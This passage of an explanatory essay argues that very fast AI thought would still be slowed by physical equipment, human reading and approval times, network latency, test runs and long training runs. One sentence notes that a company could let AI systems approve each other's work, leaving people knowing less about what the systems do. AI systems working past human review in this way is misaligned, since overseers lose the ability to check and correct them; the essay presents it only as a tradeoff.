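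Physical equipment also has speed limits. A robot arm has mass, and a camera needs time to collect light, so a faster mind can't make either work a million times faster.

Waiting for people would also slow an artificial mind's work. At NVIDIA's measured speed, a model writes a 5,000-token report in about 1.5 seconds, but a person needs about 15 minutes to read it. If a manager takes a day to approve a plan, a mind running at a thousand times human speed waits for almost three years of its own time. An AI company could remove some of these delays by letting AI systems approve each other's work, but it would then know less about what the systems were doing.

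Even other fast minds could be slow to reply. A message from New York to London and back takes at least 54 milliseconds through fibre, which is 15 hours for a mind running at a million times human speed.

Fast thought would help most in work that needs neither laboratories nor other people, such as mathematics and some kinds of programming. Programming still involves waiting for tests. If an agent writes 5,000 tokens of code and the tests take a minute, speeding up generation from 60 to 3,431 tokens per second cuts the total time from 143 seconds to 61. AI research often involves longer waits, because a large training run can take months however fast the researchers think.
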